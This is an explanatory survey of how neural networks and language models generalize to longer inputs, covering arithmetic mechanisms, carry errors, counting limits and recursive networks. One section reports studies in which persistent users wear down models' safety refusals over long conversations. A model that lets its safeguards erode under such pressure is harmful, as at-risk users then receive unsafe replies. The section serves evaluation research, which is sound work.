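A slightly inaccurate weight can limit a network to certain input sizes, even without a table or a fixed number of bends. Zhu and Chiang show this with a task in which the network receives a string and a position, such as 37, and has to report the symbol there. Its attention score should be highest at whichever position is requested.

Suppose the requested position is k and one combination of weights, which should be zero, is off by a small amount e. With convenient values for the other weights, the score d places to the right of k, compared with the score at k, is:

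2ek²d − (1 − ek)d²

If e is zero, this is −d², which is highest at d = 0, the correct position. Otherwise the peak moves to d = ek²/(1 − ek). For e = 0.0001, the peak is a quarter of a place off when k = 50, so the nearest whole position is still the right one. At k = 100 the peak is one place off, and at k = 400 it is about 17 places off. The peak shifts smoothly as k grows, but the network reads from the correct position up to about k = 70 and from the wrong one after that. Training on strings of up to 51 symbols creates little pressure to correct the error, because the answers are already right.

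Zhu and Chiang also calculated how common such errors are. For several tasks, they considered all settings of the weights within a fixed range and worked out how quickly the fraction that is right on every input shrinks as the length n grows. They then trained 20 networks per task on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested them on strings about ten times as long, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Fraction of settings that are always right | Mean accuracy on long strings |
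|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | roughly constant | 100% |
| Report the more common symbol | proportional to 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Report the symbol at a given position | proportional to 1/n³ | 60% |

For the last task, multiplying the length by ten divides the fraction of settings that are perfect by about 1,000. If these proportions already hold at a length of 51, at most about one in a thousand of the settings that are perfect at 51 are also perfect at 510. For reporting the more common symbol, the corresponding figure is about one in 16. These figures help estimate how many of the networks that could have passed a short test would also be right on longer inputs, which can't be learned from the test alone.

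The calculation treats all settings as equally likely, whereas training favours some over others. In one case, a different positional encoding made the fraction shrink much faster without reducing accuracy on long strings. The analysis still led Zhu and Chiang to redesign the network so that the error multiplied by k² stopped growing with length, and accuracy on the position task rose from 60% to 85%. As with the overflow in binary search, finding where input size affected the computation made a partial fix possible.

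### Thirty perfect networks and their circuits

Testing a network on every input in a set doesn't determine which method it uses on those inputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to compute parity on strings of six symbols. Each network had six units that carried information from one symbol to the next. All 30 networks were right on all 64 possible strings.

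He and colleagues wanted to know how many of these units held the running parity. They ran a network on two beginnings, such as 110, which has an even number of 1s, and 100, which has an odd number. They then copied some of the units' values from the second run into the first and continued the first run with an ending such as 011. If the copied units held the parity, the network should output "odd", as it would for 100011. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of two beginnings and an ending, and looked for the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time.

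Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The number needed could also change during training without affecting the score. In one network, it fell from four to three, and accuracy was 100% just before and just after the change.

These differences may be smaller than they sound. A pair of units that works 89% of the time misses the threshold while one that works 91% of the time passes, so two networks with different counts might use nearly the same method. He and colleagues also didn't test the 30 networks on longer strings, where they may all behave alike. The sorting study is stronger evidence that hidden differences can affect results on longer inputs, because it links the use of a particular layer to success or failure on those inputs.

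The experiment shows that you can't infer a network's circuit from its score, even when the test covers every possible input of a given size. He and colleagues found similar variation in five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random seed. All were at least 98.9% accurate at identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some copies needed two attention heads to carry the answer and others needed three.

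## How language models do arithmetic and counting internally

Language models learn arithmetic mostly from sums that occur in ordinary text. Researchers have looked inside several models to see whether they add with one general procedure or with separate heuristics for numbers of different sizes.

Most of this research uses numbers that the model reads as single tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 models, every whole number from 0 to 999 has its own token, so "226 − 68 =" and "2 − 1 =" are both four tokens long. The answer is also one token, which the model produces in one pass through its layers.

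### A bag of heuristics

The main case for a patchwork comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). They studied four language models, focusing on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. To find the parts that matter, they copied the activity of one part at a time from one problem into another, as Satariyan and colleagues did with carries. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The small networks in the second half of the layers then produce the answer at that position.

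Each small network contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from its inputs, and the larger that number, the more strongly the neuron promotes a fixed set of outputs. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough to keep the answers correct.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and many plots showed a simple rule. Some neurons fire when the result lies in a certain range. Others fire when a number leaves a certain remainder (when the first number is even, for example), or when its digits fit a template such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. A few fire when the two numbers are equal. The researchers call each rule a heuristic and matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one. A match required the rule to cover at least 60% of the problems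 that activated the neuron most.

Take 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. To see how such rules combine, we can add two invented rules of the kinds found in the study. One promotes results that end in 8, and the other promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule has one vote, some of the candidates score as follows:

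| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 128 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 160 | yes | no | no | 1 |

No single rule gives the answer, but only 158 satisfies all three. Some of the rules are also much easier to apply than subtraction. The last digits, 6 and 8, are enough to show that the result ends in 8, and the rough sizes of the numbers are enough to place it near 160. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, each by a different amount.

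To test this account, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because other heuristics still promoted the right answer. The researchers then took one problem at a time and disabled neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public snapshots from its training, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less. This held at every stage of training they examined, so further training had not replaced the heuristics with another method.

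This is strong evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels partly predict when they matter, but weaker evidence that the labels fully describe what the neurons do. The researchers wrote the list of rules themselves, and a neuron that matches a rule at the 60% threshold may be doing something more complicated.

On average, the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but in total those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. The model had relevant rules, but they fired too weakly or missed cases they should have covered. In typical code, a wrong line in a loop tends to cause trouble whenever the loop runs, whereas a shortfall across many small contributions could make the model get 226 − 69 wrong but 226 − 68 right.

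Some of the heuristics could also extend to larger numbers better than others. A rule about last digits would hold for numbers of any length if the model could still find the last digits, while a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,800.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A language model's accuracy on arithmetic can depend on how the problem is written, so a test using symbols may not predict how well the model does on word problems or code. Llama3-8B got 75% of 2,520 multiplications right in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether such differences arise because the model uses different neurons for each form.

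The researchers ranked the neurons in three Llama models by their influence on the answer, separately for each of the three forms, and kept those that ranked highly for every form. Disabling these shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while disabling equally many random neurons had little effect. When the researchers instead disabled all the other neurons in the later layers, performance on addition and subtraction stayed close to normal, provided they had drawn the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer.

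Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved when they were written in code or words but failed when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses one mechanism for all three forms, and that failures come from the state of that mechanism.

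The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it appear. The copied activity came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could usually read the answer from the model's activity. Some of the copied neurons may therefore have carried a finished answer instead of restoring the calculation. Also, on average, only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms. Even if the late neurons are the same, the earlier steps that extract the numbers from a sentence differ, so checking every problem written in symbols would not cover word problems.

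### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which amounts to a bounded exhaustive check with a scope of 99. None of the models passed the check, with Llama3.1-8B getting 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers.

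Inside the models, the activity for a number a closely fits a combination of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value places the number on a straight line according to its size. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that takes T steps to go round. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 68 fall on the same point, so the position gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle forms a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

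On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as in the small network for modular addition described earlier. For 68 + 57, the parts work as follows:

- On the circle of 10, 68 is at 288° and 57 is at 252°. The total is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.
- On the circle of 100, the angles are 244.8° and 205.2°. The total is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, the position of 25.
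- On the line, the total is roughly 125, which is enough to tell 125 from 25.

To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activity for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix. This restored the right answer almost as well as the real activity did. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum from the helices for the two numbers, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

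The researchers could not determine how those layers combine the two helices. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y would be enough to combine them, but they could not isolate this calculation in the network. The evidence for rotation therefore comes from the inputs and outputs of this step. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, and the researchers accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

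This version of rotation has a limited range. The largest circle wraps around at 100, much as an `int` does at its limit, so only their positions on the line distinguish 25 from 125. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Evidence about sums of two-digit numbers may therefore not apply even to sums of three-digit numbers.

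### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, computes a sum. Their method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of artificial ones, called features, which often respond to one recognisable property of the text. They then follow how the features activate one another on a single prompt.

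The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other path deals only with the last digits, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

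Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so combining the paths this way works if the estimate is off by less than 5. That is easy for two-digit numbers, but for two ten-digit numbers it requires accuracy of about one part in two billion. The same two paths could not plausibly add numbers that long by themselves, and a model would need some way to handle the digits in between. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace sums of that length.

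The model does reuse the table entry for 6 and 9 in very different contexts, as a program reuses a function. The entry is active in a column of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ends, and in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

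When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced features show a different process. Training on text teaches a model how people explain sums, which may not match how the model computes them. A tester therefore cannot use the model's explanation in place of readable source code.

The tracing method works on an approximate copy of the model, and it gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The *Polymer* example is better supported than most because the researchers changed the original model's activity and saw the predicted effect.

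### Counting the characters in a line

Some documents limit every line to a fixed number of characters. To predict where the next break comes, a model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The count isn't in the input, because the model receives tokens of varying length.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found ten features for this character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one feature and about 45 to 65 for another, and the ranges widen as the counts grow.

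The ten features overlap, unlike the entries in a table. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate counts in between. Together they trace a continuous curve through six dimensions. When the researchers moved the model's activity to another point on the curve, its prediction about the line break changed accordingly.

The model uses the same mechanism to compare the character count with different line widths. Certain attention heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whether lines are 40 or 140 characters long. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

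The individual features are therefore tied to particular counts, but the comparison built on them is not. Gurnee and colleagues tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model adapted to all of them by about the third line. They did not test whether the curve extends usefully to 400 characters. Since the features become less precise as counts grow, accuracy might decline gradually instead of failing at a fixed limit.

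They also found a fault that doesn't depend on size. In records of changes to program code, the characters "@@" mark a sensible place to restart the count. Inserting them into ordinary prose drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried did much less harm. Testing every line width with ordinary text could miss this fault.

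Some models learn to track line length better than others. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models on text wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of the line breaks, while a much smaller Pythia model predicted 64%. Most of the better models had a smooth internal curve, and GPT-2's was less clear. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data, since the number of weights doesn't explain it.

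### Whether heuristics and algorithms are rivals

The heuristics and the helix are partly two descriptions of the same activity. Both research teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that fires on sums ending in 5 as following a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as responding to one point on the circle of 10. Similarly, a neuron for even results could respond to the circle of 2, and a neuron for a range could respond to the line. Both descriptions can be right, as in line counting, where the ten features and the curve represent the same counts.

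Researchers still disagree about the step before. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of independent rules. In the helix account, the model first builds one representation of the sum, which later neurons use. If that shared representation is wrong, the later neurons should tend to go wrong together, whereas independent rules could outweigh a faulty one. The ablations so far are compatible with both accounts, and the mix of the two mechanisms may differ between models.

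Whether a method counts as memorisation or an algorithm doesn't settle whether it works for longer numbers. School addition also relies on memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15. It works at every length because the same facts apply in every column and a carry passes from each column to the next. Rotation is an algorithm, but with a largest circle of 100 it can't add ten-digit numbers on its own.

Single-token problems cannot show whether a model has a step it repeats across columns, because the model reads each number and writes each answer as a single token. A tester could check all 500,500 sums with an answer of 999 or less, and all would be the same length in tokens. With longer numbers, Llama 3 has to match up several tokens and carry between them, which these experiments never require. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

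### Training on longer sums

Barman, Naim and Asher, whose argument about plus and quus appeared earlier, trained language models further on addition, using numbers of up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits depending on the model, and then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

Besides ordinary training, Barman and colleagues tried several kinds of help. A "column" version supplied the digits of both numbers already sorted into columns and used a separate component to write the answer. An "auxiliary" version added a numerical code for each number to the usual text and rewarded the network during training for keeping track of digits and carries. A third version, based on a method called Abacus, marked each digit's place within its number. Some of the results were:

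| Model and version | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy in that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, ordinary | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M, column | 6 digits | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, auxiliary | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
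| Qwen3-0.6B, auxiliary | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The column version of OPT-125M is the clearest example of how small checks can mislead a tester. It made no mistakes on the test sums in its training range, but failed almost every time when the numbers were three or four digits longer. Several of the ordinary versions were already unreliable in the training range, so a small check would have caught them.

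The comparison between the two improved versions of Qwen3-0.6B also shows that accuracy in the training range is a poor way to choose between networks. The auxiliary version did better there, but the Abacus version was right more than three times as often on the longest numbers. Abacus makes it easier to match digits of the same place value, which Huang and colleagues' theory identified as an obstacle for addition, but it doesn't supply a procedure for carrying.

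Models given the whole procedure did not always follow it. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote a correct set of steps for only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right.

They also checked whether better internal information about numbers leads to better length generalization. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activity as input, to predict the last digit of the sum just before Llama-3.2-1B wrote its answer. After ordinary training, the probe was right 12.7% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. After auxiliary training, it was right 84.8% of the time, but the model still got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in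 training.

The ordinary version got 94% of sums right in its training range, so a network can work out the digit despite a low probe score. A high score also doesn't mean that the network can add at every length. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both representing long numbers and adding them, and that their probes don't fully separate these abilities. The probe used only numbers up to 999, so it can't show whether the last digit was still readable in the much longer sums that the network got wrong.

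## How deployed language models behave as inputs grow

The companies behind the leading language models mostly keep the weights secret, so outside researchers can't search these models for heuristic neurons or turn them into short programs. They can still give a model longer and longer inputs and see how the errors change.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 10,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted the models for just the answer and counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Despite this lenient marking, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

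Most of the mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places, for example computing 2741 + 1356 as 27410 + 1356, which gives 28766 instead of 4097. In a carry error, the model carries when a column, including any incoming carry, adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 2741 + 1356, the tens column adds up to 9 and the hundreds column to 10. Carrying from the tens by mistake gives 4197, and failing to carry from the hundreds gives 3097.

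Wrong carries and misaligned numbers account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly wrong carries, while the other two models more often misaligned the numbers.

A mistake in hand-written code could also affect borderline columns. If a programmer wrote "carry if the total is at least 9" instead of "at least 10", the program would get every column that adds up to 9 wrong, so testing 4 + 5 would reveal the mistake. The language models got most borderline columns right and some wrong, possibly because they write the leftmost digit first and so have to decide each carry before writing the digit of the column that produces it. A rough estimate of the column's total is enough to decide the carry if the total is 3 or 17, but not if it is 9 or 10.

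### Better at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for longer numbers. Bie and colleagues attribute this to how numbers are split into tokens. OpenAI's software splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left and puts any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Numbers whose length is a multiple of three have no shorter token.

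A comparison across models supports this explanation. Misalignment errors also rose and fell in steps of three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in the same way. The Gemini models, which appear to read one digit at a time, did not show this pattern. The models most often shifted a number by one full token, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one place for the Gemini models. Grouping may still help overall, because the models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors.

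A loop that adds one digit at a time would not show this pattern. A hand-written program that worked in blocks of three could show it if the programmer had mishandled the last block, but that fault would probably appear by the time the numbers had four digits. In GPT-5 the pattern is clearest in long numbers, so a tester who tried only short ones might miss it. The pattern also means accuracy at one length is a poor guide to accuracy at the next.

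### Slips that add up

The carry errors depend on size in a simpler way. Bie and colleagues compared them with a process that gets every ordinary column right but has a fixed chance p of making an error at each borderline column, independently of the others. If a sum has n borderline columns, the chance that the process gets them all right is (1 − p)^n.

About 19% of columns are borderline. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. If there is an incoming carry, the digits have to add up to 8 or 9 instead, which nine and ten pairs do, so the total is again 19. Each column therefore has a 0.19p chance of a slip, and the chance of a correct d-digit sum is about (1 − 0.19p)^d:

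| Digits | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 83% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 83% |

Even a correct procedure fails more often on longer inputs if the model carries it out unreliably. A column in a 100-digit sum is no harder than one in a 10-digit sum, but the model has ten times as many chances to make a mistake.

Small tests measure this kind of fault quite well. The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 contain 3,800 borderline columns, so a model with p = 1% would make about 38 slips. If a model made none, p would probably be below 0.08%, and the chance of a slip in a 100-digit sum would be below about 1.5%. Small tests can't set any such limit for quus.

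This estimate assumes that p stays the same as numbers get longer, say from 10 digits to 100, which Bie and colleagues' comparison doesn't test. They used only sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, and set p for each model to match its error rate on those sums. They then counted how many borderline columns the model got right before its first slip. The results were close to the prediction for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, but several others slipped less often than predicted at the last borderline column. This is decent evidence that slips within a long sum are roughly independent.

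Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could write and run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and Python's addition is size-uniform. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

### The same test on models from late 2026

Newer models add much longer numbers correctly. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, with 20 sums at each of five lengths. The leading models ran with reasoning on, so they could write out steps before answering, and each had a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. Some of the results were:

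| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The top three models also got every multiplication right, including products of two 20-digit numbers. Part of the improvement over Bie and colleagues' results may come from removing the prompt's instruction to write just the answer.

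A model with p = 1% would have only about a 2% chance of getting all 20 of the 100-digit sums right, so these models are clearly more reliable than that. But 20 sums are too few to show that errors at 100 digits are very rare. A model that got 14% of such sums wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The errors on the longest sums had two causes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the token limit, but their wrong answers differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. A user could not spot these errors without checking the sum. At 1,000 digits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens in 17 of its 18 failures, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 8 of its 11. These failures are more like those caused by a buffer that is too small, because the model may have been following a correct procedure without room to finish it.

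### Addition written out step by step

A model that writes out its steps still has to learn to use them well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies how this ability changes during post-training, which turns a model of raw text into an assistant. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, suits this study because its developers released a copy after each of three stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and the third rewards it for answers that can be checked automatically.

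Dalton gave each copy 128 sums at each of three lengths, once asking for only the answer and once asking for the steps as well. Across both prompts, all three copies got at least 97.7% right at two digits. At six digits, accuracy was 68%, 60% and 73% after the first, second and third stages.

Writing out the steps raised the final copy's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. This 6.2-point gain was the only one at any stage too large to put down to chance, although it was not clearly larger than the 5.0-point gain after the first stage. When Dalton gave each copy the steps another copy had written, all three did best with steps from the final copy. The last stage therefore seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

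These percentages cover only sums for which the model finished its answer, so they make the final copy look better than it would to a user. The final copy finished its answers under both prompts for all 128 two-digit sums but only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums. The first copy, which was less accurate, finished its answers under both prompts for 127 of the six-digit sums.

Dalton also searched the public post-training data for the test sums. Of 98 different two-digit sums, 76 appeared word for word, compared with one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. There are few short sums, so training is likely to have included many of them, and a model may answer them correctly from memory. A complete check at a small size therefore consists largely of the cases a model is most likely to have seen, a problem that does not arise with hand-written code.

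The copies of the model also did best on sums that we would expect to be hard for a program. They scored 97% or more on sums in which a carry passes through every column, such as 9999 + 1. They did worst, at 66–74%, on sums with digits that suggest carrying but don't produce a long chain of carries. A tester who chose long chains as the most demanding cases would have got a misleadingly good score.

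The final copy was also less accurate when it had to write answers backwards, scoring 57% compared with 86% on a different set of sums in the usual order. School addition produces the units digit first, so writing the answer backwards should make carrying easier. The format may have been unfamiliar, but a model that had learned school addition as a general procedure should have done better.

### An abrupt limit on counting

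Written steps help less when the input has no distinct parts for them to refer to. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked them to count the items without tools. They tested each length in ascending order to find the length beyond which a model was usually wrong.

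This limit was 627 items or fewer in every case where it could be located, and the median was 50. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated errors, and then failed within a narrow range. Accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth as long as the limit, or about 30 items for a limit of 300.

Independent errors can't explain such a sudden drop. If every item had the same chance of causing an error, a model that was right 80% of the time at 300 items would still be right 78% of the time at 330. These models behave more like quus, and testing Claude Fable 5 on every length up to 300 would not reveal its failure at 350.

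The threshold also depends on details that shouldn't matter. One leading model could count up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning didn't change the median limit, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. They attribute this to models being unable to match a written note to one of many identical items. The columns of a sum are easier to keep track of, which may be why the leading models can add 100-digit numbers but can't count 700 commas without a tool.

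### Safeguards in long conversations

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. Testers often check these safeguards with a single message, while real conversations can run to hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

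OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) later reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted, and The Decoder reported the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a further update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users at very different levels of risk.

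Researchers outside the company have published actual rates for smaller models. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies was as follows:

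| Reply | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the sixth and 28% at the fifty-first. If every reply had a fixed 10% chance of being unsafe, a longer conversation would be more likely to contain an unsafe reply somewhere, but the sixth reply would still be safe 90% of the time. The preceding conversation must therefore have made later replies riskier. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model has partly complied, its own earlier replies make it more likely to comply again.

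They do not attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of messages, the repeated pressure and the model's own concessions all increased together. Making the same requests after equally long but harmless conversations would help separate these causes. The results also depend on a single classifier and two requests, so they show that safeguards can weaken under pressure but not how often this happens in ordinary use. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, found a similar decline over a much shorter span, with the median safety score falling from about 9.5 to 5.5 in three turns.

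Long inputs that don't pressure the model have less consistent effects. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant or loosely related text to harmful requests that required the model to use tools. As the text got longer, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast less often, while GPT-5 kept refusing most requests. A lower refusal rate didn't always mean more harm, because long inputs also made some models worse at carrying out tasks, and at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless ones.

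### How far the comparison with arithmetic goes

In both arithmetic and safety, a model's good performance on short inputs can be a poor guide to its behaviour on long ones, but the two cases have little else in common.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a reply to someone in distress is safe, whereas every sum has one right answer. Researchers therefore rely on a classifier or a panel of experts, and a different judge could find a different rate of unsafe replies. The right reply can also change as the input gets longer, while the rule for addition stays the same. A question about medication may be harmless by itself but call for caution if the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier.

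A conversation's size can also be measured in several ways. Salmani and Lewis counted turns, Hadeliya and colleagues counted tokens, and *DelusionEval* (2026) tracked GPT-5.4's behaviour over up to 400 earlier messages. OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT notices warning signs spread across separate conversations, which may each be short. A model could be reliable by one measure and unreliable by another, so it isn't clear which quantity a tester should limit when setting a scope.

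No useful scope is small enough to check completely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. Salmani and Lewis's search of short conversations, which they call exhaustive, covered every combination of just two sampled messages per turn, or 2,048 conversations at a time. All safety testing of conversations relies on samples, and the tester has to decide which ones resemble real use.

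Developers can test models at the lengths people use in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends this for models that work unattended for hours or days, after the company's existing tests missed problems that appeared in long runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during these runs, and that training them to remember helped them keep to what users wanted for longer.

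## Networks trained to repeat one checkable step

Testing a model at the lengths people use doesn't show that it works at other lengths. To prove that a network works at every length, researchers need to know that it does the same thing at every step, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Some have therefore designed networks that repeat the same step, so that a finite check of that step can support a claim about inputs of any size.

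### Addition by a network that calls itself

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) contains the first proof of this kind for a trained network. The paper uses a design called the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which the network calls small programs instead of writing the answer directly. The network is an LSTM, the type that stayed perfectly accurate in Liu and colleagues' parity tests. Its memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step.

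For addition, the network works on a grid with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. A pointer marks one place in each row. The network receives only the four symbols under the pointers and the identity of the program it is running. At each step, it either calls another program or ends the current one. Ordinary code carries out the most basic programs, which write a symbol or move a pointer.

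To add 268 and 157, the network should do the following:

1. The program ADD starts at the units column, which contains 8 and 7. It calls ADD1, which writes 5 in the answer row and a carry of 1 in the next column.
2. ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one place to the left.
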